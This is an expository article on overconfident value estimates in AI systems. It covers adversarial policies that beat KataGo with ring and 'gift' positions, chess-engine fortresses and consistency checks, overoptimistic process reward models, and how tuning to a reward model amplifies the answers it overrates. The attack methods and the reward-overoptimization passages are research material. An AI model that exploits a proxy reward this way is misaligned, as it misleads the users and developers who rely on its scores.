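In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), several of the same researchers followed up by attacking later networks, which had trained on ring positions for longer. They found that each repair stopped the known attackers but left KataGo open to new ones. The table combines their results with the earlier ones.

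| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Second retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attacker | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Second retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | "Gift" attacker | 512 | 0% |
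| May 2024 | Third retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Third retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |

In the "gift" attack, which doesn't involve a ring, the attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that capture, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network has an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

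In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attacker and the second retrained ring attacker to the training games, which explains why both attackers had collapsed by May. Training the third retrained ring attacker took 293 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor, beyond the training of the attacker it started from, compared with more than 41,000 days for the network it beat.

A person can treat all these rings as one category with one simple defence, capturing the stones inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. The network doesn't seem to generalise in this way. Adding positions to its training corrects its estimates for the rings they contain and some similar ones, but its estimates can still be wrong for a ring of a different size or with a different group inside it. Testers who measured the gap only on the kinds of ring in the training games would probably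 conclude that the repair had succeeded.

### Nine rounds of repair and a different architecture

Tseng and colleagues also tried to exhaust the possible attacks. Over nine rounds, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the repaired KataGo. During each repair, 18% of KataGo's games were against the attacker, and the rest were ordinary self-play. The repaired program quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker at 256 visits.

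After nine rounds the final attacker still won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Two new attackers, which had not trained against any intermediate versions, won 81% and 91% at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The repairs therefore protected KataGo against some attacks when it searched more. They also made it slightly weaker in normal play, where the original network won 66% of games against the repaired one. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as the repairs, which limited how many rounds the researchers could run.

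Another possible cause was the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points, which might make a large ring hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, in which every layer can combine information from the whole board. The original attacker, which had never trained against this program, won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits. A retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits, a setting at which the researchers estimate that the program plays at about the level of the best humans or slightly above.

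Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation, although a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays against copies of itself may stop exploring and settle on a faulty way of judging groups. Wu's conjecture is also consistent with this result, since a transformer could learn to count the same liberties more than once.

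### KataGo since May 2024

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and KataGo began releasing larger networks that month. The *Extra Networks* page on KataGo's website warns that one privately tuned network, trained in late 2024 and posted in April 2025, may lack some fixes for blind spots because that work was continuing through 2025. The page also describes very large groups and capturing races as difficult for Go networks in general, though Wu considers these a separate problem from rings.

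The page gives no win rates against trained attackers and doesn't mention rings by name. It is evidence that maintenance continues, but it doesn't show whether current networks judge rings correctly. The earlier repairs are a reason for caution, because each looked successful until somebody trained a new attacker.

### What a trained opponent can find

Wang and colleagues say they didn't know about the ring weakness until their attacker found it. Simple hand-written strategies, such as playing random moves near the edge of the board or mirroring KataGo's moves, almost never beat the patched program. A trained opponent can therefore reveal an overestimated category that nobody thought to list. But the opponent only produces games, and a Go expert had to study them to work out what the positions had in common.

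Failing to find a category of positions that a program misjudges is weak evidence that none exists. The original ring attacker made little progress for several hundred days of computing, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The starting network also seems to matter. An attacker that started as a copy of KataGo had made no progress after 50 million training steps, by which point other attackers were clearly improving. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, an alternative that requires less computation because it searches for situations in which an agent fails instead of training an opponent.

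Win rates measure calibration only indirectly. Later versions of the ring attacker won fewer games against an early, weak KataGo network than against stronger ones. The expert's analysis suggests that the weak network judged the rings no better but made more defensive moves, some of which happened to save the ring. To find out whether a repair has corrected the value head, testers would need to compare its estimates with outcomes in ring positions as well as count wins.

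### Whether rings matter without a hostile opponent

Wu's figure supports the objection that these positions hardly ever arise unless someone sets out to create them. A category this rare barely changes the overall calibration gap. People who review ordinary games with KataGo will seldom see the error, and the attacker's 95.7% win rate doesn't measure how often KataGo is wrong in normal use.

The objection is right about the average, but the misjudgement doesn't depend on a hostile opponent. Wu had found it a couple of years earlier when he tested other programs on ring-shaped groups. If a ring arises in an ordinary game, a player who consults KataGo may get a confident and completely wrong answer. KataGo also makes rings more likely, because it picks moves partly by estimated value and overrates positions in which it has a ring. The expert examined ten games that the attacker lost, and in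 all of them KataGo had still formed a ring or come within one stone of forming one.

Hostile opponents are also easy to find once the weakness is public. The expert learned the method from the attacker's game records and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional would almost never lose with that advantage. A random sample of past games would not reveal such opponents, and it would contain very few rings. The same sample-size problem affects the design of a test before release.

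Playing strength can't replace such a test. A rating is based on game results, which depend mostly on choosing better moves than the opponent in ordinary positions. A program can earn a high rating without accurate probabilities, and the rating provides almost no information about a category of positions that normal opponents rarely create. Tseng and colleagues tracked their transformer and a convolutional network during training and found that each became more vulnerable to the original ring attacker as it became stronger. Using playing strength to choose the best-calibrated version would therefore have selected one of the versions that lost to the attacker most often.

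## Chess engines: blocked positions and tests that need no correct answer

Players and researchers collect chess positions that computers get wrong, so some overrated categories are already well known. Revealing how badly KataGo misjudges rings, by contrast, required a trained attacker. The best-documented category in chess is the fortress, a blocked position that an engine scores as winning although neither side can win it. Chess engines are so much stronger than people that nobody can check most of their estimates directly, so researchers have developed tests that don't require the correct answer.

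### What an engine's score means

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, searches a very large number of positions and scores them with a small neural network. The scores are in pawns, so +3 means an advantage worth roughly three extra pawns. Monroe and Chalmers point out in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) that these scores aren't probabilities, but that +3 roughly corresponds to a more than 99% chance of winning.

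Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's design. It uses a much larger network and searches far fewer positions. Its value head gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. The networks in *Chessformer* (2026), a later paper by Monroe, Chalmers and three co-authors, also give all three. Unlike AlphaZero's single number, these probabilities distinguish a certain draw from a position that either side could win.

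Any conversion from pawns to probabilities uses only the score, so, like temperature scaling, it can't correct an error confined to one kind of position.

### A drawn position scored at +7

In a fortress, the side that is behind has set up a defence that the other side can't break. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) includes an extreme example in a test set. White has a king and five pawns, and Black has the same plus three bishops and a knight. But all the pawns are blocked, and Black's king, knight and two of the bishops can barely move behind them. The third bishop moves only on light squares, so it can't attack White's pawns, which all stand on dark ones. White draws by moving the king back and forth between two dark squares.

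Monroe and Chalmers describe a computer tournament game in which Leela, using a network they had trained, was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress and drew. Stockfish scored one position in the fortress at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for over 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers's largest network put the chance of a draw from the same position at 76.3% and Stockfish's chance of winning at 21.5%.

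Stockfish kept its estimate of 99% for over 100 moves without finding a way to win, which is stronger evidence against the estimate than the draw, since one draw can't refute it. We can't tell from this game how often this happens, because Monroe and Chalmers chose it to illustrate the strengths of their own network.

As in Go, searching more positions doesn't necessarily help. A chess game is drawn after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. If the search stops before that point, the stronger side still has its extra pieces at the end of every line, and the evaluator scores these positions as winning too.

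Monroe and Chalmers describe a similar failure in another game, in which Leela trapped one of Stockfish's rooks and Stockfish's score turned against it only several moves later. Their network gave Leela a 40.3% chance of winning at the time of the trap. When they removed the white pawn that made the trap possible, the estimate fell to 17.1%, although Leela's side was now a pawn better off.

### Estimates that predict the system's own play

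A chess network can learn its estimates from game results or from another engine's evaluations. Monroe and Chalmers trained their largest network on 500 million games that an earlier network had played against itself. A network trained on Stockfish's evaluations, such as one mentioned as related work in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), can learn Stockfish's errors. If Stockfish scores a fortress at +7, the training data label it as almost certainly winning, even if every game from that position ends in a draw. More data of this kind can't correct the error, but game results can if the games reach fortresses and the defender holds them.

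To examine what a value head learns from self-play, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which one move clearly wins and a Leela network's intermediate layers rank that move first, but its final output prefers another. On average, the value head gave the player with the winning move a 21.6% chance of winning before the move and 75.6% after it. If correct play always wins these positions, the first estimate is about 78 percentage points too low.

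The estimate is consistent with the network's move probabilities. The policy head gave the winning move an average probability of only 16.9%. Sandmann and colleagues averaged the value head's estimates for the positions after each legal move, weighting each by the policy head's probability for that move, and got a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. They explain that the value head, like AlphaGo's value network, predicts results under the kind of play in its training games.

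Another of their experiments complicates this explanation. Leela uses search to choose moves in its training games, and when the researchers ran that search on the puzzles, it favoured the winning move in 99.4% of them. Leela would therefore probably win most of these positions in self-play, so 21.6% is too low even as a prediction of its own results. Sandmann and colleagues think these positions most likely never occurred in training, so the network had no chance to learn from their results.

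### The Penrose positions and a varied team of players

Zahavy and colleagues tested whether more varied training would help. Their Penrose set of 53 positions is named after the physicist Roger Penrose, who had proposed one of them as a puzzle that people understand and computers don't. The set also includes a second Penrose position, variations on both, and fortresses and other blocked positions. A program passes a position if its estimate after a search is within a fixed margin of the correct value, which is 0 for a loss, 0.5 for a draw and 1 for a win. Zahavy and colleagues mention margins of 0.25 and 0.1. With the wider margin, an estimate of 0.7 would pass if the position were a draw.

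A team of ten players shared one network, with an extra input that identified the player. Player 0 was rewarded only for its results. The other nine also earned a reward for placing their pieces differently from the most similar teammate, and this reward reversed if they became too different. In total, the team played as many training games as a single AlphaZero.

| Program | Positions passed, out of 53 |
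|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 24 |
| Player 0 of the team | 26.7 |
| Team, with a rule that picks one player | 26.3 |
| Team, if any player passes | 29 |
| Stockfish 15 | 30 |
| Crystal 4.1 | 31 |

The fractions are averages over three evaluations. AlphaZero and the team searched with 100 million simulations per position, and Stockfish and Crystal had 20 minutes. Crystal is a version of Stockfish with added code for detecting fortresses.

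Counting every position that at least one player passed, the team passed five more than AlphaZero, but this count requires knowing the correct answers. Without them, a program needs a rule for deciding which player to trust. Zahavy and colleagues used a rule that picks the player with the lowest estimate among those close to the highest. Like Double Q-learning, it is meant to reduce overestimation. The team's variety produced more correct estimates, but the rule didn't reliably select them and did no better than always trusting player 0. The differences are also small, and they come from one training run for AlphaZero and one for the team.

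Training on the difficult positions had a much larger effect. In a separate experiment, Zahavy and colleagues started half of AlphaZero's self-play games from puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions. Its score on the Penrose set rose from 3.64% to 96.23%, and reached 100% with more exploration and with some games starting closer to the 50-move limit. These percentages aren't comparable with those in the table.

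These scores come from positions that AlphaZero had practised. When the researchers trained it on a random 36 of the 53 positions, it passed 15 of the other 17, most of which closely resembled positions in the training set. When they instead held out one of the two original Penrose positions and all its variations, it passed only 2 of those 17. KataGo's repairs had a similar limit. To test whether a repair has fixed a whole category, testers should hold out complete families of positions rather than a random sample.

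### Positions that must have the same value

The Penrose set works because people know the answers. For most chess positions nobody does, but it is often possible to say that two positions must have the same value. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela on four such rules:

- **Rotated or reflected board:** without pawns or castling, the direction of the board makes no difference.
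- **Forced move:** if a player has only one legal move, the value should be the same before and after it.
- **Swapped colours:** if White and Black exchange positions, and the turn passes to the other side, the player to move has the same chances as before.
- **Recommended move:** the value should stay about the same after the move the engine considers best.

Fluri and colleagues tested the first rule on 200,000 generated positions without pawns, and for each position recorded the largest difference in evaluation across several rotations and reflections. They tested each of the other rules on 400,000 positions from a database of games. Leela searched 400 nodes per evaluation and gave values from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The table shows how often the evaluations differed by more than a given amount.

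| Rule | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large differences were rare but still appeared in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move it gave Black no chance, because White could force checkmate. Stockfish also violated all four rules, though its numbers aren't directly comparable with Leela's.

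Increasing Leela's search eightfold, to 3,200 nodes, reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered positions to make the evaluations disagree more. The algorithm found up to nine times as many large differences as random sampling did.

### Why passing proves little

If two positions have the same true value y, and an evaluator gives them s₁ and s₂, then

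$$\max\bigl(|s_1 - y|,\ |s_2 - y|\bigr) \ge \frac{|s_1 - s_2|}{2}.$$

If the two estimates are 0.9 and 0.3, at least one must therefore be wrong by 0.3 or more, even when nobody knows y. The estimates don't show which one it is, or whether it is too high or too low. They also don't prove poor calibration, which depends on averages.

Passing the checks proves even less, because an evaluator that gave every position the same value would satisfy all four rules. Fluri and colleagues warn that finding no violations doesn't mean there are no errors, as in the fortress game. An engine can misjudge a fortress in the same way after the colours are swapped, in which case that check finds no violation. The recommended-move check would probably miss the error too, because Stockfish's score stayed above +3 for over 100 moves. Its implied chance of winning therefore stayed above 99% and could change by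 less than one percentage point between moves.

Sandmann and colleagues' comparison of a position's estimate with the estimates one move later is a more recent consistency check of this kind. The two averages differed by only 1.4 points on puzzles where the value head was far too pessimistic. Consistent estimates can share the same error, so testers also need actual outcomes, which they can get by playing many games to the end from the position in question. Researchers test evaluators of mathematical reasoning in much the same way.

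### The same checks on language models

Consistency checks are also useful for forecasts, because a tester doesn't have to wait for the outcome. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, the probability that it wouldn't. The two should add up to 1. The sum was off by more than 0.2 for 52.6% of 175 questions with GPT-3.5 and 10.9% with GPT-4. Rewording a question changed GPT-4's forecast by more than 0.2 in 12.5% of cases. Both models are long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

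A fourth check used Bayes' rule, which requires P(A | B)P(B) to equal P(B | A)P(A). GPT-4 failed it 58.8% of the time, but comparing this with the other failure rates is misleading because Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the difference between the two products before applying the threshold of 0.2. A difference of 0.04 was therefore enough to fail.

Fluri and colleagues also tried to fix the inconsistency by instructing the models to work out the opposite question and answer both together. GPT-4's failures on opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded questions and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. The researchers treat this as only slight evidence that better consistency on one check doesn't carry over to others. Even so, it is a good reason to keep some checks out of training and prompt design, because a developer who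 tunes a model to pass every available check has none left for testing whether its estimates have improved.

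## Evaluators of mathematical reasoning that are too hopeful on hard problems

To test an evaluator of mathematical reasoning, researchers have a language model finish a partial solution several times and count how often it reaches the correct answer. These tests have found some evaluators to be moderately too optimistic on ordinary competition problems and far too optimistic on harder ones.

### What a process reward model scores

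Language models usually solve mathematical problems in written steps. A process reward model scores each step, typically from 0 to 1, based on the problem and the steps so far. Programs use the scores to choose between finished solutions or to decide which partial solutions to continue.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, distinguish two kinds. One learns to judge whether a step contains an error. The other learns to predict whether a solution that starts with these steps will end in the correct answer. To train the second kind, developers take a partial solution, have a language model complete it N times, and count the K completions with the correct answer. The loss for a score r is

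$$-\frac{K}{N}\ln r - \left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)\ln(1-r),$$

which is lowest on average when r equals the true chance of success.

A correct step doesn't necessarily make success likely. For example, "Let n be the number of tiles" may be a sensible start to a problem that the language model almost never solves. A score of 0.95 would then be reasonable if it measured whether the step is correct, but far too high as an estimate of the model's chance of solving the problem.

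The chance of success also depends on which language model continues the solution. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the error has two parts. If q₁ is the chance of success for the model that produced the training data, and q₂ the chance for the model now in use, then

$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2).$$

Suppose an evaluator gives a partial solution a score of 0.85, and a strong model would complete that solution correctly 90% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time. The score is 5 points too low for the strong model and 55 points too high for the weak one. The evaluator's input contains only the problem and the steps, so it can't give the two models different scores. We can therefore read a score as a probability only if the evaluator learned to predict success and the model and problems resemble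 those in the evaluator's training data.

Qiao and colleagues measured both parts on mathematical problems with images. When the language model stayed the same, the errors centred on zero for familiar problems but were much larger on a geometry collection they had left out of training. When a weaker model continued the solutions, the scores were too high on average, especially on unfamiliar problems.

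### Eight completions from every step

Park and colleagues tested three open evaluators, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B and ReasonEval-7B, on solutions by six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote eight solutions per problem, then eight new completions from every step of each solution. The researchers treated the share of correct completions as the true chance of success from that step.

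Eight completions give only a rough measure of the chance of success from a single step. If the true chance is 50%, the standard error is about 18 percentage points. This noise averages out when the calibration gap is computed over many steps, and it adds at most 0.031 to the Brier score. The Brier score here compares the evaluator's estimates with success rates instead of single outcomes, so a perfect evaluator would score close to zero.

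The problems came from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems at five levels of difficulty, and the AIME, a considerably harder American invitational examination. Park and colleagues used all 60 AIME questions from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of the Qwen evaluator, their main case, before and after a correction described below.

| Language model | Single attempts correct, MATH500 | ECE, MATH500 | Single attempts correct, AIME | ECE, AIME |
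|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.4% | 0.236 → 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.237 → 0.152 | 2.7% | 0.284 → 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.155 → 0.141 | 9.3% | 0.401 → 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.098 → 0.086 | 8.9% | 0.355 → 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.131 → 0.091 | 7.8% | 0.476 → 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.110 → 0.086 | 14.1% | 0.508 → 0.069 |

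Most of the error was overestimation. Park and colleagues also computed a Brier score that counts only estimates above the true rate, and it accounted for 71–92% of the full score on MATH500 and at least 96% on AIME. These are small models from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current leading systems solve such problems.

### Harder problems and weaker models

For five of the six language models, the expected calibration error (ECE) was much higher on AIME than on MATH500. The highest ECE was 0.508, for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, where its Brier score was 0.414, up from 0.148 on MATH500. If the evaluator overestimated in every bin, which is likely given the Brier scores, the calibration gap was 51 percentage points.

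Park and colleagues say that overestimation is also worse for weaker language models. That is true on MATH500, where the weakest model had the highest ECE and the strongest had the lowest. But on AIME, the weakest model, Llama-3.2-1B, had the lowest ECE and R1-Qwen-7B had the highest. This may be because the evaluator lowers its scores after a weak model's obvious mistakes, while a stronger model's failed solutions look sound for longer.

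Llama-3.2-1B again has the highest calibration error, 0.492 on AIME, under a variant of ECE that gives every bin equal weight. Hardly any of its solutions succeeded, so the gap between estimated and actual success in each bin was close to the bin's average estimate, and those averages range from near 0 to near 1. The evaluator therefore gave this model fewer high scores, but those high scores were almost always wrong.

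### One correction for every score

Park and colleagues first tried temperature scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression, which are all standard corrections. Histogram binning sorts scores into bins and replaces each score with the success rate in its bin. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never falls as the score rises, so it can correct different parts of the scale by different amounts.

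All three correction methods use only the evaluator's score. They helped with Llama-3.2-1B, whose chances of success the evaluator overestimated almost everywhere, but they typically failed on AIME. Suppose steps with a score of 0.9 lead to success 75% of the time on MATH problems and 20% of the time on AIME problems. A correction fitted to the MATH problems changes 0.9 to 0.75 for both sets, which is still 55 percentage points too high for AIME.

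Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, report an evaluator whose error changed direction on hard problems. The evaluator belongs to their employer, FuturixAI, and estimates whether a finished answer is correct. They fitted a two-parameter correction to 1,024 answers to problems of mixed difficulty, then froze it and used the corrected scores to train a small language model. On 5,584 training problems, the average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the share of correct answers. In a separate run on the 1,758 problems that the language model had mostly failed before training, the average score was 0.28 but only 17% of answers were correct, so the scores were 11 points too high on average. Lowering every score would reduce this overestimate but worsen the underestimate in the other run.

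The selection of problems explains some of this gap. Even an evaluator that is calibrated on the whole set will tend to overestimate on problems chosen because the model failed them, unless it can recognise exactly which ones they are. The results also come from one training run per setting. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting the correction on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. They don't report doing so, but refitting it on a hundred labels from coding problems reduced the ECE on those problems from 0.142 to 0.090.

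### Using the problem and the step

Park and colleagues' correction uses the problem and the solution steps as well as the score. They replaced the evaluator's output layer and made small adjustments inside the network, training on solutions to 500 other MATH problems. They trained a separate version for each language model, which addresses the mismatch between models.

The new output layer gives three numbers, the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the chance of success. The 10% quantile is a cautious estimate that the true chance should fall below only a tenth of the time. For a quantile level β, an estimate r and an observed success rate p, the loss is

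$$\beta \max(0,\, p - r) + (1-\beta)\max(0,\, r - p),$$

averaged over the three levels. At β = 0.1, an estimate that is 0.2 too high costs 0.18, while one that is 0.2 too low costs 0.02. Raising the estimate slightly costs 0.9 for each unit if the true rate is below it and saves 0.1 if the true rate is above it. The two balance when the true rate is below the estimate 10% of the time.

The table's corrected figures use the 50% quantile. The AIME results are more impressive because the training data contained no AIME problems. R1-Qwen-7B's Brier score fell from 0.414 to 0.069. On MATH500, ECE sometimes improved only slightly, and the version with equally weighted bins got worse for two of the six models.

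Low error on AIME doesn't always require much discrimination, though. Llama-3.2-1B's corrected ECE of 0.004 is about the same as its success rate, so an evaluator that always output 0 would do roughly as well. For R1-Qwen-7B, always outputting 0 would give an ECE of about 0.14, twice its corrected ECE.

### Two attempts or fourteen

Park and colleagues' formula, log(1 − C)/log(1 − p), gives the number of solutions a program should write to have a chance C of getting at least one correct answer, where p is the chance that each solution is correct. If the program overestimates p, it will write too few. For example, if C is 0.95 and the program estimates p at 0.8, it writes two solutions. If p is actually 0.2, it needs 14, and the two it writes will include a correct answer only 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the time.

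Park and colleagues tested the rule with C = 0.99 and a limit of 64 attempts. The program used the evaluator's score for the question alone to set the number of attempts before it wrote anything. With the uncorrected Qwen evaluator, it averaged 1.04 attempts on MATH500 and 1.25 on AIME. These averages were the same for all six language models because the evaluator had no information about which model would answer.

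Under this rule, one attempt is enough only if the estimate is at least 0.99. The averages therefore imply that the evaluator gave a 99% chance or more to at least 96% of the MATH500 questions and three quarters of the AIME questions. Llama-3.2-1B gets 0.4% of its AIME attempts right, so many of those estimates must have been almost 99 percentage points too high for it. Scoring a bare question may be an unfair test of an evaluator that was trained on written steps, but the program relied on these scores.

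Under the rule, Llama-3.2-1B lost most of the benefit of repeated attempts. It then answered 22.8% of MATH500 questions correctly, compared with 47.6% when it always made 64 attempts and kept the highest-scoring one. With the corrected evaluator's 10% quantile, it made about 41 attempts on average and got 46.2% right. R1-Qwen-7B got 85.7% right with about 20 attempts, close to its 86.4% with 64.

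On AIME the corrected evaluator saved few attempts, since it allotted an average of 58 to 64. Compared with always making 64 attempts, accuracy was 7 points higher for Qwen-2.5-7B and 9 points lower for R1-Qwen-7B. With only 60 questions, these differences are weak evidence that the evaluator either helps or hurts accuracy.

If the 10% quantile estimate is too high only 10% of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer is at least 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%. The proof of this guarantee assumes that new problems resemble the calibration problems, which AIME problems don't, and that the program can pick out a correct answer whenever there is one.

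### When a good ranking is enough

Picking out that answer requires ranking the solutions well, and Park and colleagues agree that this doesn't require calibration. When scores are too high because the problem is hard, or because of a mismatch between language models, the excess will often be similar for all solutions to that problem and largely cancel when they are compared.

An evaluator can be better calibrated and still choose worse solutions. Using the poorly calibrated Qwen evaluator to choose among 64 solutions raised R1-Qwen-7B's MATH500 accuracy from 75.6% to 86.4%. ReasonEval was better calibrated to begin with, according to Park and colleagues, but using it to choose lowered the same model's accuracy to 62.8%.

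A ranking can also be useful across problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a language model estimated its own chances of resolving 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 resolved conjectures, but it resolved nine, or 10.3%. A randomly chosen conjecture that it resolved still had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unresolved one 71.4% of the time, so someone with a fixed budget could reasonably have started with the highest estimates.

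The reply fails when a decision depends on the size of the number, such as when a program decides whether to stop, try again or give no answer. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies another such decision, whether the score from an evaluator that uses few resources is reliable enough to skip a check that uses more. It distinguishes calibration from sharpness, which is how far a score is from 0.5. Average sharpness was 0.358 on the hardest of three groups of MATH problems and about 0.45 or higher on the other two. A score with a sharpness of 0.358 is about 0.14 or 0.86, which is still extreme enough to make a program skip the second check, but sharpness doesn't show whether skipping it is justified.

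An evaluator that overrates one kind of faulty step can rank it above a correct one. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that training can magnify this error. In a standard form of reinforcement learning, the best policy weights each step by exp(r/β), where r is the evaluator's score for the step and β sets how closely the policy must stay to the original model. At β = 0.1, overrating a faulty step by 0.3 multiplies its weight by about 20. The same effect applies to reward models trained on human preferences.

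### Other corrections from 2026

Quantile regression predicts each quantile separately, so the 90% quantile can come out below the 50% one. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, prevent this by learning a single curve that gives every quantile and never decreases. They use optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. On AIME, their method reduced the Brier score by an average of 66%, compared with 47% for their own version of quantile regression.

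Neither version made the estimates accurate on AIME. For R1-Qwen-7B, the ECE was still above 0.42 with both, while Park and colleagues reported 0.069 for their method. The two papers report different ECEs for the uncorrected evaluator (0.770 and 0.508), so their results aren't directly comparable.

Li and colleagues address the noise in the training data. An estimate of K/N from 16 completions has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points when the true chance of success is 50%, but ordinary training treats it as exact. Their evaluator learns a distribution over the chance of success, and the width of this distribution measures how reliable the estimate is. Using both the estimate and its reliability to choose among 16 solutions raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the underlying network.

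When Qiao and colleagues compared this method with their own, it chose slightly better answers than an ordinary evaluator but was less well calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.286 compared with 0.257. Their own method reduced the average ECE to 0.186. It combines several estimates, giving more weight to those that should be most reliable for the step in question, and then shifts weight towards the lower ones. Like the pessimistic methods for Atari, it corrects overestimation without measuring its size for the language model in use, so a much weaker model might need a stronger shift.

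All these methods depend on what the original evaluator can distinguish. Ma and colleagues warn that theirs can't recover useful estimates from an evaluator whose scores are unreliable. When they applied it to ReasonEval's scores for Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500, the Brier score worsened from 0.143 to 0.216.

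## Reward models: what happens when a language model is tuned to a proxy

Unlike evaluators of mathematical reasoning, reward models often score answers to requests that have no right answer to check against, such as requests for a poem or advice. Developers then train language models to earn higher scores from these reward models, which moves the language models towards whatever kinds of answer the reward models overrate. A kind of answer that was rare in a reward model's test data can therefore make up most of what users later see.

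### What pairwise comparisons determine

The formula that turns two scores into a preference probability is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. To train a reward model with it, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one a person preferred. If the preferred answer A has score r<sub>A</sub> and the rejected answer B has score r<sub>B</sub>, the loss is

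$$-\ln P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \ln\left(1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}\right).$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two answers score equally, 0.13 when the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the comparisons don't determine whether an answer that scores 4 on one prompt is better than one that scores 1 on another.

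The size of the differences between reward scores depends on how often people disagree. If 88% of people prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when A's score is about 2 higher than B's. If every label follows one fixed ranking, scaling up all the differences keeps lowering the loss, and the reward model becomes overconfident about close pairs.

A reward model trained on pairs can thus be calibrated only in its predictions of preferences. Among pairs where it gives the higher-scoring answer an 80% chance of being preferred, people should choose that answer 80% of the time. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. They used half the pairs to fit a two-parameter curve that converts score differences into probabilities, and the other half to measure the expected calibration error (ECE). The ECE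 was 2.8 percentage points for their own reward model and 8.8 for ArmoRM, an older one.

Peng and colleagues used a language model to sort about 186,000 answers into four levels of user satisfaction, based on what users wrote next. They then trained a reward model to predict these levels. Because each label applies to a single answer rather than a pair, the reward model's scores should be comparable across prompts. On 948 other answers, it was better than pairwise-trained models at separating those that users had liked from those they hadn't. This is what the theory predicts, although the test favours the new model because its labels came from the same procedure as the training data.

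Accuracy on pairs also depends heavily on which pairs the testers choose. In Peng and colleagues' results, the reward model Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B picked the better answer in 92.2% of RM-Bench's easy pairs. On the hard pairs, which test whether a model can ignore misleading style and length, it was right 47.8% of the time, slightly below chance.

### The best of 64 answers

Suppose the true quality of a language model's answers follows a standard normal distribution. A reward model scores 95% of the answers exactly right. The other 5% belong to a category that it overrates by 2, although their true quality has the same distribution as the rest. The mean overestimate across all answers is 0.05 × 2 = 0.10. The reward model ranks 96% of randomly drawn pairs correctly, because it misranks a pair only when an ordinary answer is better than an overrated one by less than 2.

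Now a program samples 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With φ and Φ for the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal, a random answer scores below s with probability

$$F(s) = 0.95\,\Phi(s) + 0.05\,\Phi(s-2).$$

An answer from the overrated category wins if the other 63 all score lower, so the chance that the winner comes from that category is

$$64 \times 0.05 \int \varphi(s-2)\, F(s)^{63}\, ds \approx 0.675.$$

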